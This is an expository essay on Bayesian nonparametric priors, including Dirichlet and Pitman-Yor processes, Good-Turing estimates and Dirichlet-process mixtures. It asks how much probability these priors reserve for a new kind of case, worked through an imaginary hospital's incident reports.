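# Bayesian nonparametric priors that reserve probability for new explanations

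## The question and the terms it needs

Bayesian nonparametric priors are probability distributions for problems in which the number of groups, causes or parameters needed to describe the data is not known beforehand. The best known is the Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. For almost twenty years it interested mainly mathematicians. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) recounts how it became a practical tool once simulation methods could carry out its computations. Statisticians now use it and its generalisation, the Pitman-Yor process, to sort genes, words and the electrical signals of neurons into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance.

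At every stage, both processes give an explicit probability that the next case will belong to a group never seen before. This probability is attractive to anyone who has to prepare for unfamiliar kinds of harm, but it is less clear what it measures. The new group may be another item of a familiar kind, or it may represent something that existing ideas about the problem cannot explain. A prior that allows for one of these does not necessarily allow for the other.

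### A hundred incident reports

An imaginary hospital's safety monitor has collected 100 incident reports and sorted them into groups by type: 60 falls, 25 medication errors, 12 equipment failures, 2 cases in which staff treated the wrong patient, and 1 fire. Each report also gives the harm in extra days of care. The number of reports so far is n, here 100, and the number of groups among them is K, here 5. The monitor needs to estimate how likely report 101 is to be of a type not among the five, and how much harm the hospital should expect from it.

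A simpler question illustrates the Bayesian terms. Suppose the monitor considers only two possibilities for the long-run share of falls, 50 per cent and 60 per cent, and gives each a probability of one half before reading any report. These probabilities are the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For the observed 60 falls in 100 reports, the likelihood is 8.1 per cent if the true share is 60 per cent and 1.1 per cent if it is 50 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which is 88 per cent for the higher share and 12 per cent for the lower. The predictive probability that report 101 is a fall is the average of the two shares, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which is about 59 per cent.

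The marginal likelihood is the probability that the whole model, including its prior, gave to the data in advance. Here it is the average of 8.1 and 1.1, or 4.6 per cent. Bayes' rule divides by it when rescaling, and statisticians also use it to compare models. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, warn that it depends strongly on features of the prior that hardly affect the posterior. If the monitor starts from a flat prior for the average harm of a fall and then makes its range a hundred times wider, the estimate from the 60 reports of falls will barely change, but the marginal likelihood will drop to about a hundredth of its value. This sensitivity matters for new types because a type with one report or none has little or no data to outweigh the prior.

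Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering of the same 100 reports has the same probability. It lets the monitor reduce the sequence of types to five counts, but it is a strong assumption about the hospital. If both wrong-patient cases and the fire happened in the last week, just after a move to a new building, the order of the reports may be the most informative part of the data, and an exchangeable model does not use it.

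The monitor needs a mixture model to answer the question about harm, because counts alone are not enough. In a mixture model, each type of incident has its own distribution of harm, called a component, and the overall distribution is a weighted blend of the components. Falls might typically lead to two extra days and wrong-patient cases to ten, with individual reports scattered around those values. The kernel is the fixed family that all components come from, such as bell curves on a logarithmic scale of days. A cluster is the set of reports that share a component. The monitor has already labelled the types in this file, but without labels the same model can infer from the harm figures which reports belong together.

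### A type that is not on the list

The oldest method for predicting the next type is Laplace's rule of succession. With five types on the list, the monitor adds one to each count and divides by 105. Falls get 58.1 per cent, medication errors 24.8, equipment failures 12.4, wrong-patient cases 2.9 and fires 1.9. These probabilities add up to one, so a sixth type has zero probability.

The monitor could lengthen the list. If the list included radiation overdoses, of which there are no reports, they would get a probability of 1/106, or 0.9 per cent. If it included ten such unobserved types, the chance that report 101 is of one of them would be 10/115, or 8.7 per cent. The forecast of novelty from the same 100 reports therefore depends on how many types the monitor thought to list, and any type missing from the list still gets a probability of zero.

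That zero is permanent because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero makes the posterior zero as well, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes. A hypothesis that starts at zero is in effect already refuted, which is a problem for a learner if the hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore makes open-mindedness a formal condition for learning, meaning that the prior must give some probability to everything that has some probability in reality. This condition is hard to meet when the modeller cannot write down everything that might happen.

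Suppose that the omitted type is a chemical spill, and that spills begin to occur. The hospital's mixture model would probably group them with equipment failures, and its estimate of the typical harm from an equipment failure would shift to accommodate them. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the general result. The posterior stays within the support of the prior, roughly the set of distributions to which the prior gives some probability, and moves towards whichever of these is closest to the truth as measured by likelihood. That approximation may be good enough for the monitor's purpose or badly wrong. The model's own calculations contain no warning, because it gives probability zero in advance to the data that would mislead it in this way.

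A type can be missing because the monitor judged it impossible or because the monitor never thought of it. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, stresses the difference. An observer in unfamiliar country who expects crows and meets a giant panda had no prior belief about pandas, not even that their probability was zero. Bayes' rule keeps new beliefs coherent with old ones, so it cannot be applied where there was no old belief. Richard Price raised the same difficulty in his appendix to Bayes's essay of 1764. He imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of sides, and argued that the first throw shows only that the solid has the side thrown and that the theorem applies only after that.

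After a new mineral is discovered, a chemist can add it to the list of possibilities and take a little probability from all the others to make room. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) discusses this repair, which it likens to adding an option to a list, and notes that where the new option comes from remains an open question. (Cromwell's rule is the advice never to give probability zero to anything that could conceivably be true.) The paper also reports a crime-solving test in which, in 20 per cent of cases, participants went from zero to high confidence in a hypothesis in a single step, which Bayes' rule forbids. This finding shows how people revise their opinions but is not evidence that they do so well.

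### What a nonparametric prior changes

The logician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 that the list should contain a permanent extra entry for sorts "not yet come out". He gave a rule for its probability but, as Zabell points out, no clear reason for it. The modern reason depends on assigning probabilities to how reports will group rather than to named types. Before the first report arrives, a monitor who has never thought of chemical spills cannot hold an opinion about them. The monitor can still expect, without naming any type, that the second report will be of the same type as the first, that a few types will account for most incidents, or that the next report will match none of the earlier ones. Nonparametric priors of the Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor kind put probabilities on such groupings. In Zabell's account, exchangeability also becomes an assumption about groupings, namely that the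 probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of its groups.

The reserve is the probability, before report 101 comes in, that it will open a new cluster. Under these priors the reserve is positive after any number of reports, and an explicit formula with one or two adjustable numbers gives its size. If a chemical spill then occurs, the model opens a sixth cluster that later spills can join.

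A model can have a positive reserve without infinitely many clusters. The monitor could keep an ordinary mixture model and be unsure of the number of types, with some probability on five, some on six, and so on. Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum, in *Non-parametric models*, a chapter of an online textbook, compare this option with the nonparametric one, which posits an infinite number of categories, most of them unused, so that the model never runs out. Rao (2015), in *Dirichlet process mixtures and nonparametric Bayesian approaches to clustering*, explains the difference. If the number of types is finite but unknown, it might be seven, and it would still be seven after a million reports. Under a Dirichlet process, the number of types is infinite, any finite file contains only some of them, and more keep appearing as the file grows. The two approaches may give similar forecasts for the next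 report, but they express different beliefs about whether the hospital will keep producing new types over decades.

The model needs unlimited capacity from the start because the Bayesian framework has no provision for changing the model or the prior according to how much data has come in. *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference* (Linero, 2025) takes this point from the statistician Radford Neal. A prior that suits a thousand reports should also suit ten, so the monitor cannot start with five types and legitimately switch to a larger model when five prove too few.

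### Two readings of "explanation"

Rao introduces nonparametric priors by describing a world of unbounded complexity, in which one expects larger datasets to need "more complicated explanations (e.g. larger numbers of clusters)". This is a fair motivation for the method, but the word "explanations" is ambiguous, because in ordinary speech and in science a new explanation is often something other than an additional cluster.

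On what may be called the component reading, a new explanation is another component of the kind the model already has. Report 101 concerns a chemical spill that led to fourteen extra days, and the model adds a sixth cluster with its own typical harm. The model's other assumptions stay the same: harm is still a number of days, it still scatters around a typical value in the shape the kernel prescribes, and the order of the reports still carries no information. Goodman and his co-authors show this in a few lines of code for people's heights. Every new class receives an average and a spread from the same two distributions, which the programmer wrote down before any data arrived. Rao's usage fits this reading, because the several plausible explanations the chapter describes for ambiguous data are different ways of grouping the same observations.

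On the theory reading, a new explanation is a different account of why the incidents happen. Suppose an investigator notices that falls, medication errors and equipment failures all become more frequent and more serious on nights when a ward is short of nurses. This account adds no sixth type of incident, and it might even reduce the number of types, since three of them now share a cause. But it adds a variable that the reports never recorded, and it changes the forecast, because the expected harm of the next incident now depends on how many nurses are on duty. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses "new explanation" in this sense, for a hypothesis that scientists devise when none of their current models accounts for the data. It adds that the Bayesian framework specifies how to update belief in a hypothesis, but not how much belief to give one that was created to fit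 the data.

The two readings separate the monitor's two questions, and the reserved probability answers only one of them. It gives the chance that report 101 will need a new entry in the hospital's filing system, and its accuracy depends on how well the prior suits the hospital. If the hospital's whole understanding of incidents is about to fail, a sixth cluster would be at most a symptom. The failure could also happen without a new cluster, because every incident on a short-staffed night may still be a fall or a medication error.

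Practitioners have been careful about how much they claim for these models. Gershman and Blei say that they determine the number of components but do not solve model choice in general. Linero observes that work on Bayesian models that grow with the data has mostly concerned clustering and hidden features, and adds a free-form correction to a regression. The correction lets the data change the modeled relation between recorded variables and the outcome, though Linero does not regard it as a complete fix for a wrong model either. It could reveal an odd relation between harm and the patient's age, but it could find the staffing effect only if someone had recorded staffing or something that varies with it.

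Still, the two readings sometimes coincide. Rao describes the problem of spike sorting, in which an electrode in an animal's brain picks up electrical pulses from an unknown number of nearby neurons, each with a characteristic pulse shape. In a Dirichlet-process model of the recording, each cluster stands for one neuron, so a new cluster amounts to the claim that another neuron is firing, which is clearly an explanation. The clusters can be read this way because neuroscientists already knew that neurons produce the pulses and roughly what form the pulses take. This reading is less secure in Gershman and Blei's main example, where they fit a mixture to people's reaction times and describe the clusters as latent causes, such as separate cognitive processes. They caution in a footnote that the model characterises these processes on the assumption that they exist, and that only further experiments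 can establish that they do.

The components of a mixture model do not have to be bell curves. A statistician could in principle use causal models or computer programs as components, and a new cluster might then come with a new theory. One component might include staffing as a cause and another the age of the equipment. But the model could add either component only if the statistician had found a way to include both causes, and anything else that might turn out to matter, in the distribution from which new components are drawn.

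## The probability that the next case is new

Statisticians have long studied the monitor's question about report 101 as the sampling of species problem, with species in place of incident types. Zabell reviews the main probabilistic theories of induction and finds that, like Laplace's rule, they start from a fixed list of types. Laplace's rule adds one to each count. The English logician W. E. Johnson, and later the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, replaced the one with an adjustable number a, so that a type with c reports gets the probability (c + a)/(n + ta), where t is the number of types on the list. Changing a changes how quickly the forecasts move from equal probabilities towards the observed frequencies, but a type missing from the list gets zero probability whatever the value of a.

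### The black ball

In *An essay on probabilities*, De Morgan adds an extra entry for a new type and gives it the same weight as a listed type with no reports. With t listed types and n reports in total, a listed type with c reports gets probability (c + 1)/(n + t + 1), and the extra entry gets 1/(n + t + 1).

If the monitor had five types in mind before the first report, the extra entry gets probability 1/106, the same as radiation overdoses got as a sixth listed type. The difference appears when a report falls into the extra entry, a case for which De Morgan did not fully specify the rule. He later took t to be the number of types in the sample so far, which grows as new types appear, whereas Zabell prefers to fix it at the number known before sampling began. It was also unclear whether any single probability distribution over sequences of reports would yield De Morgan's forecasts at every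 stage.

A simple urn removes the second doubt. It starts with one coloured ball for each of the t listed types and one black ball that stands for any new type. For every report, someone draws a ball at random. A coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour, and the black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour. After n draws the urn holds n + t coloured balls and one black ball, so the chances exactly match De Morgan's rule.

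In the modern version, the black ball has a weight α, which need not be 1, and starts alone in the urn, so the first report is always of a new type. After n reports, the next is of a new type with probability α/(α + n) and of a known type with probability c/(α + n), where c is the number of reports of that type. With α = 1 and the hospital's 100 reports, the probability of a new type is 1/101, or 0.99 per cent. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes the urn as "mental" and interprets the beliefs it represents as bets on novelty.

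The same rule can also be derived from long lists, by a method that the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman found in the 1970s. Suppose the monitor lists 1,000 types and gives each a weight of a = 0.001 in Carnap's formula. The 995 types without reports then have a combined probability of 0.995/101, or 0.985 per cent, almost exactly the black ball's chance. With Laplace's weight of 1 per type, their combined probability would be 90 per cent. As the list grows without limit and the weight per type shrinks so that their product stays at α, the combined probability of the unseen types approaches α/(α + n). The probability of any particular unseen type goes to zero, so the limit describes groupings and abundances instead of named types.

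### The Dirichlet process and the restaurant

The urn produces forecasts one at a time. Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wanted a prior over whole probability distributions, with large support and a tractable posterior. He remarked that meeting one of these requirements makes it harder to meet the other.

His solution builds on the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one positive parameter per share, and the average of each share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. To update the distribution, we add one to a category's parameter for each observation in that category. Laplace's rule is the case where every parameter starts at 1.

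Suppose each incident type has a parameter φ, say its typical harm in days, and the base measure G₀ is the distribution from which each new type's φ is drawn. A random distribution over φ is a Dirichlet process with concentration α and base measure G₀ if, for every division of the range of φ into finitely many pieces, the probabilities it assigns to the pieces have a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are α times the probabilities G₀ assigns to them. For example, if α is 1 and G₀ puts 80 per cent on a week or less and 20 per cent on more than a week, the two parameters are 0.8 and 0.2. Ferguson proved that the condition can hold for all divisions at once.

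The forecasts follow from Ferguson's main theorem, by which the posterior after n observed values is again a Dirichlet process, with one unit of mass added to αG₀ at each observed value. The next value therefore falls in a set A with probability (αG₀(A) + the number of earlier values in A)/(α + n). Let A be a narrow interval around the typical harm of a fall, containing only the 60 falls. If G₀ is continuous, αG₀(A) approaches 0 as the interval narrows, so the probability approaches 60/(α + n). By the same argument, every other known type has probability equal to its count divided by α + n. The probabilities of all known types add up to n/(α + n), which leaves α/(α + n) for values of φ that no earlier report had.

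In the same journal issue, Blackwell and MacQueen (1973) proved the converse in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*. They showed that when the urn allows a continuum of colours, the proportions in it converge, as draws continue, to a random discrete distribution drawn from Ferguson's prior. Probabilists at Berkeley later described the scheme as the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables, and each newcomer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number already sitting there or opens a new table with probability proportional to α. In this report, the customers represent reports and the tables represent clusters.

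Ferguson considered the discreteness a drawback. A draw from the process puts all its probability on separate points, so two observations will eventually be exactly equal, which makes no sense for measurements such as height. In a Dirichlet-process mixture, these ties are useful because they occur among the hidden φ's. Two reports belong to the same cluster exactly when they share a φ, and their recorded days of care can still differ.

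### A discount on every known type

The Pitman-Yor process, named after the probabilists Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, adds the discount d. It can be defined by dividing up a stick of length one. The first type receives a random fraction of the stick, the second a random fraction of what is left, and so on indefinitely, and each type's φ is drawn from G₀. The j-th fraction has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 − d and α + jd (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014, *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*). When d is 0, this is the Dirichlet process.

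With α = 1 and d = 0, the first three types on the stick have average shares of 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent, and all later types together average 12.5 per cent. With d = 0.5, the first three average 25, 15 and 10 per cent, and the infinitely many later types together average 50 per cent.

Under the Pitman-Yor prior, after n cases, the next case belongs to a known type seen c times with probability (c − d)/(α + n) and to a new type with probability (α + dK)/(α + n). Each of the K known types gives up d, which is added to the weight for a new type. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues describe the corresponding urn in *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*. When the black ball is drawn, it goes back with a ball of a new color that has weight 1 − d, and the black ball's own weight increases by d. A new type is therefore more likely after a run of new types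 than after an equally long run of known ones.

For report 101 in the hospital, the two processes give these probabilities in per cent.

| Type | Reports so far | Dirichlet, α = 1 | Pitman-Yor, α = 1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 60 | 59.41 | 58.91 |
| Medication errors | 25 | 24.75 | 24.26 |
| Equipment failures | 12 | 11.88 | 11.39 |
| Wrong patient | 2 | 1.98 | 1.49 |
| Fire | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
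| New type | 0 | 0.99 | 3.47 |

The discount hardly changes the probability of another fall but halves the probability of another fire. It also raises the reserve for new types from 1 to 3.5 per cent, a difference that adds up over many reports. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability that none of the next 100 reports is new is 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 199/200, which is exactly one half. Under Pitman-Yor it is about 9 per cent, so the monitor should be about 91 per cent sure of seeing at least one new type by report 200.

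These figures assume that the monitor knows the type of every report. When only the harm figures are available, the number of clusters, K, is uncertain. The Dirichlet reserve stays the same because it does not depend on K. The Pitman-Yor reserve becomes an average over the possible values of K, and would be 4 per cent if K were equally likely to be five or seven.

### How quickly types accumulate

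The expected number of types, K, is the sum of the probabilities reserved for a new type at each successive report. *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (Wallach, Dicker and colleagues, 2010) compares how K grows with the number of reports, n. It grows roughly as α log n under the Dirichlet process and as a constant times n to the power d under Pitman-Yor. With α = 1, the Dirichlet process gives an expected 5.2 types in 100 reports, 9.8 in 10,000 and 14.4 in a million. Pitman-Yor with α = 1 and d = 0.5 gives about 21, 224 and 2,255.

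The hospital's five types are therefore typical of a Dirichlet process with α = 1 and well below what Pitman-Yor with d = 0.5 would predict. A monitor who adopts the larger reserve of 3.5 per cent is also adopting the Pitman-Yor prior, and the first hundred reports are already evidence against it because they produced a quarter of the types it predicts.

The growth of K is also the best guide to which process suits a subject. As a body of text grows, its vocabulary follows a power law like that of the Pitman-Yor process, and words that occur only once keep appearing. Wallach and colleagues regard the process as particularly well suited to language. In population genetics, drawing the black ball represents a mutation, and α sets how often mutations happen. Bacallado and colleagues know of no comparable genetic interpretation of d. In most other applications, including incident reports, neither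 α nor d represents a mechanism that anyone could measure separately.

### Singletons and the Good-Turing estimate

Another estimate of the reserve, the Good-Turing estimate, needs no prior. Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next report is new is the number of singletons divided by n, where a singleton is a type with exactly one report. This is plausible because the type of a report taken out of the file is missing from the other 99 only if that report was a singleton. The estimate is therefore the share of reports that would have been new had they come last.

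The hospital's file has one singleton, the fire, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 per cent. Two other, hypothetical hospitals each have 100 reports that fall into 40 types. In one, 30 types are singletons and the other ten account for 70 reports. The other has no singletons, with two reports for each of 20 types and three for each of the remaining 20. With α = 1 and d = 0.5 as before, the reserves in per cent are as follows.

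| Rule | 5 types, 1 singleton | 40 types, 30 singletons | 40 types, no singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pitman-Yor | 3.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Good-Turing | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The Dirichlet row is constant because the probability depends only on α and n, which are the same for every file. Under a Dirichlet process the expected number of singletons stays close to α however long the file grows, so it is about one when α = 1. The 5-type file has exactly one singleton, and its Dirichlet and Good-Turing figures agree. A file with 30 singletons would be close to impossible under this prior, yet the probability reserved for a new type would still be 0.99 per cent.

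The Pitman-Yor reserve depends on K, and Favaro and colleagues explain how this relates to counting singletons. In a large sample from a Pitman-Yor process, the fraction of types that are singletons approaches d. The reserve is then approximately dK/n, and dK is approximately the number of singletons, so the Pitman-Yor and singleton-based estimates converge. In the file with 30 singletons, the fraction is 30/40, or 0.75, and a discount of 0.75 would have given a reserve of 30.7 per cent. The gap between 20.8 and 30 per cent is therefore a sign that 0.5 is the wrong discount for that hospital. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, gives an exact result for samples of any size. If the shares of the types come from a Pitman-Yor process, the Bayesian estimate corresponds to Good's original formula, which uses expected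 numbers of types where the familiar estimate uses observed numbers.

That replacement causes large errors in small files. Good-Turing estimates the total probability of all types seen r times as r + 1 times the number of types seen r + 1 times, divided by n. In the 5-type file, the fire, seen once, gets 2 per cent. The wrong-patient type, seen twice, gets zero because no type was seen three times, and falls also get zero. The estimates add up to only 3 per cent instead of 100. Good knew of the problem and proposed smoothing the counts before using them. Favaro and colleagues show that Pitman-Yor does something similar for large n, in effect replacing the uneven numbers of types seen once, twice and three times with fixed proportions of K.

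Estimating the probability of a new type is harder still for later reports. In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin extended the estimate to these reports with a series of alternating signs. For report 201 in the 5-type file, the series gives (1 − 2 − 12 + 25 − 60)/100, or minus 48 per cent. The Bayesian formulas give 0.5 per cent under the Dirichlet process and 2.5 per cent under Pitman-Yor.

### The assumptions behind the rules

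A few assumptions are enough to force the restaurant rule. The most basic is exchangeability of groupings, which means that the probability of a grouping depends only on the group sizes. Under the Dirichlet rule, the probability of the grouping of a whole file is the product of the probabilities for each report in order of arrival. The denominators are α, α + 1, α + 2 and so on, however the reports are grouped. Each new cluster contributes a factor α to the numerator, and a cluster that grows to size c contributes 1 × 2 × … × (c − 1). A different order only rearranges these factors, so the rule satisfies the assumption. In the Pitman-Yor rule, the numerators for successive new clusters are α, α + d, α + 2d and so on, and a cluster that grows to size c contributes (1 − d) × (2 − d) × … × (c − 1 − d), so the product again depends only on the sizes.

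In Zabell's presentation, the theorem Kingman proved in 1978 shows that every exchangeable grouping is a mixture of "paintbox" processes. A paintbox is a list of shares for the types, which may add up to less than one. Each report falls into a type with probability equal to its share, and any probability left over goes to incidents that are the only ones of their kind. In an endless series of reports, a new type therefore either never occurs again or occurs infinitely often.

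The shares in the Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor processes always add up to one, so under both, the hospital's fire is certain to be followed by others eventually. A monitor who believes that 2 per cent of incidents are freak accidents that will never recur cannot express that belief with either process. A paintbox whose shares add up to 98 per cent would express it, and its reserve would never fall below 2 per cent, whereas the Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor reserves shrink towards zero as the number of reports, n, grows. The Dirichlet reserve shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the Pitman-Yor reserve shrinks more slowly.

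Exchangeability alone allows a vast range of priors. Sufficientness postulates, a term statisticians take from Good, narrow that range by restricting which features of the recorded cases a forecast may use. Johnson proposed that the probability of a listed type should depend only on its own count and on the total number of cases, n. For three or more listed types, this leads to Carnap's formula. Bacallado and colleagues review the setting where the list is no longer fixed and every type that occurs has a positive share. There, if the probability of a new type depends only on n, and the probability of a known type depends only on n and its own count, the prior must be a Dirichlet process.

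If the reserve may also depend on K, the result is Pitman-Yor. Zabell proved this in 1997, also assuming that no grouping has probability zero. His theorem has one exception, when the file contains only one type. A hospital that has recorded only falls may treat this as evidence that no other type will ever occur, and the formula then needs a correction unless that possibility is ruled out in advance.

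When the probability of a known type may also depend on K, the postulates lead to a wider family, the Gibbs-type priors. The probabilities of known types remain proportional to c − d, but the reserve can be a more general function of n and K. *Are Gibbs–type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues, 2015) classifies priors by the reserve alone. The reserve depends only on n if and only if the prior is a Dirichlet process, and only on n and K if and only if the prior is Gibbs-type.

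The parameter d may be negative in the Pitman-Yor family, and the number of types is then finite. Laplace's rule for a list of 15 types, for example, sets d = −1 and α = 15, so the probability that the next case is new becomes (15 − K)/(15 + n). For the hospital, with ten types still unobserved, this is 10/115, or 8.7 per cent. Each new type on a finite list leaves fewer to find, so an unusually large K lowers the probability of another new type. With a positive d it raises that probability, and the monitor may have chosen the sign of d before the first report.

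De Blasi and colleagues regard a reserve that depends on n alone as "too restrictive", because K summarises how varied the sample is. Bacallado and colleagues consider a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which links many populations through a common stock of species, for 900 samples of the vaginal microbiome. Because the samples are equally large, the model assigns each the same probability of yielding a new species, although some are plainly much more diverse than others. Hospital wards could differ in the same way, with one seeing only falls and another seeing an unfamiliar kind of case every month.

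Letting the reserve depend on K solves this problem but not the one shown in the last two columns of the table. Both hospitals have 100 reports in 40 types. In the first, three quarters of the types have occurred only once. In the second, every type has recurred, which is fair evidence that few remain to be found. The Good-Turing estimate of zero for the second hospital is too low, but a reserve of 20.8 per cent for both is hard to defend. Any Gibbs-type prior with fixed parameters gives them equal reserves, because the reserve depends only on the numbers of reports and types, not on the sizes of the clusters.

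Turing seems to have been the first to see that the counts of the other categories help to estimate a category's probability. Zabell illustrates this with a die that has an unknown bias towards one face, the other five being equally likely. If 100 throws give one face 20 times and every other face 16 times, the first face is probably the favoured one and its probability is about 20 per cent. If another face has come up 40 times, the face with 20 is one of the five ordinary ones, and the best estimate for it is 12 per cent, although its own count and the number of throws are the same as before. Zabell concludes that ignorance about the categories amounts to exchangeability of groupings and nothing more, and that any narrower postulate assumes something about the categories, even if the assumption goes unstated.

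De Blasi and colleagues agree that, in principle, it would be best for the reserve to use all the cluster sizes. They defend the Gibbs-type family as a compromise because the general case leads to very complicated formulas and it is unclear how a person's opinions should translate into a dependence on every size. Putting priors on the parameters is a partial solution. A prior on α makes even the Dirichlet reserve depend on K, and a prior on d makes the Pitman-Yor reserve depend on the sizes too. The postulates then hold only for each fixed value of the parameters, not for the forecasts the monitor uses.

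### Giving up exchangeability

Under both processes, the next case joins a known cluster with a probability that grows with the cluster's size, so a few large clusters dominate. This is a poor assumption for some purposes. Wallach and colleagues examine an alternative, the uniform process, which other researchers had introduced to find patterns in DNA. Every known cluster gets the same probability, 1/(α + K), and a new one gets α/(α + K), so neither formula includes the number of reports.

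For the hospital with α = 1, the chance of a new type is one in six, or 16.7 per cent, the same as the chance of a fall or of a fire. With 40 types, the chance of a new one in either hospital would be 1/41, or 2.4 per cent. This chance falls as the number of types, K, increases, whereas under Pitman-Yor it rises. K still grows without limit, approximately as the square root of 2αn.

This rule is not exchangeable, as three reports show. With α = 1, the probability that the first two share a type and the third is new is 1/2 × 1/2, or one quarter. The probability that the first and third share a type and the second differs is 1/2 × 1/3, or one sixth. Both groupings consist of a pair and a single report, so an exchangeable rule must give them equal probability, as the restaurant rule does with one sixth each. Here the denominator α + K depends on how early the new types arrived, so reordering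 the reports can change the product.

Wallach and colleagues argue that the uniform process's dependence on the order of the data matters less than one might think. When they shuffled the data, the probability of a given grouping could change very little compared with the differences in probability between groupings. On a collection of carbon nanotechnology patents, the uniform process also assigned higher probability to unseen documents than the Dirichlet process did. Wallach and colleagues add that exchangeability is an assumption, and a doubtful one for dated material such as news stories.

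The result supports using the uniform process to sort documents into groups of similar size, but the argument from dates is weaker. In a file ordered by time, the monitor needs a forecast that responds to recent change, such as the cluster of unusual incidents after a move to a new building. The uniform process's forecast for report 101 depends only on α and K, so it would be the same if the fire and the wrong-patient cases had happened in the first week instead of the last.

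## What a new cluster can contain

The urn and the restaurant give the probability that report 101 is of a new type, which was the monitor's first question, but they contain no information about harm. The Dirichlet-process mixture adds the harm figures and a description of what any new type could look like. *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems* (Antoniak, 1974) worked out the theory for cases where the values drawn from a Dirichlet process are hidden and the statistician sees only observations that depend on them.

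### From hidden parameters to recorded harm

To generate a file of reports, the model first draws a distribution over φ from the Dirichlet process with concentration α and base measure G₀. This amounts to breaking the stick described earlier. For each report, the model then picks a type with probability equal to its share and draws the harm from the kernel f(x | φ) using that type's φ.

Suppose the monitor records harm on a scale where 0 means two extra days of care and each step up doubles the figure, so 1 means four days and 3 means sixteen. The kernel is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean φ and variance 1. A type with φ = 0 leads to between one and four extra days in about two thirds of cases.

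In a real file without labels, the monitor must infer the clusters from the harm figures alone. There are 115,975 ways to group ten reports, so nobody computes the posterior exactly for a file of useful size. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) reviews the standard alternative, a simulation that removes one report at a time from its cluster and reassigns it given all the others. This step is justified because exchangeability lets the monitor treat any report as the last to arrive.

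The assignment rule combines the restaurant's counts with the harm figure x:

- A known cluster k has weight n_k × f(x | φ_k), where n_k is the number of other reports in the cluster.
- A new cluster has weight α times the average of f(x | φ) over all values of φ, weighted by G₀.

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. A report can therefore be more likely to join a small or new cluster than a large one if the large cluster's kernel gives it a very low density.

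Suppose a file has 50 falls in a single cluster with φ = 0, and α is 1. Report 51 records sixteen days, so its harm figure x is 3. G₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The kernel's density three standard deviations from its centre is 0.00443, so the known cluster has a weight of 50 × 0.00443, or 0.222. In a new cluster, φ has variance 100 and x has variance 1 around φ, so x is normally distributed with variance 101, and its density at 3 is 0.0380. The probability that report 51 belongs to a new cluster is 0.0380/(0.222 + 0.0380), or 14.6 per cent.

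If the simulation opens a new cluster, it draws φ from the posterior based on G₀ and that one report. Here the posterior has mean 2.97 and variance 0.99, so the estimate for the new type is close to sixteen days, give or take a factor of about two.

The calculation assumes that the average harm of a fall is known exactly. Fifty reports leave it slightly uncertain, and accounting for that uncertainty lowers the figure to 13.7 per cent.

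### Before and after the observation

Before report 51 arrived, the probability that it would open a new cluster, called the reserve, was 1/51, or 2.0 per cent. The 14.6 per cent is the probability that it opened a new cluster, given its harm. If the harm had been two days, this probability would have been 0.2 per cent, and if it had been 128 days, above 99.99 per cent. The average of these later probabilities over all possible harm figures, weighted by each figure's probability under the model, is exactly 1/51.

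The harm figures therefore determine which reports count as new without changing how many the model predicts. The monitor needs the reserve to plan next month's staffing, and the later probability to decide whether to investigate the current report, unless that report's text already makes its type obvious.

### What the monitor settles in advance

A new cluster is only a new value of φ, so the variables and kernel chosen at the start limit what it can contain. For example, if a chemical spill injures visitors but does not lengthen any patient's stay, data on extra days of care will not record the harm. The model may then miss the event entirely, even if it reserves a large probability for new clusters.

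The kernel in the example gives every type a single typical harm, with the same scatter of about one doubling around it. A type of incident that is usually harmless and occasionally disastrous does not fit this kernel, so the model would tend to split it into two clusters. The monitor can make the kernel more flexible by letting φ include a variance as well as a mean. *Lectures on Bayesian nonparametrics* (Nguyen, 2015) works through the standard version, in which averaging the kernel over G₀ gives Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve.

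Statisticians use that version largely because its integrals have exact solutions. But it makes the spread of the means in G₀ proportional to the variance of the cluster, so the model assumes that types with widely scattered harm also tend to have averages far from the centre. Nothing about hospitals supports this assumption. Görür and Rasmussen (2010) compared this form with a less restrictive one for mixtures of bell curves and found that the less restrictive form can describe data better with little or no extra computation.

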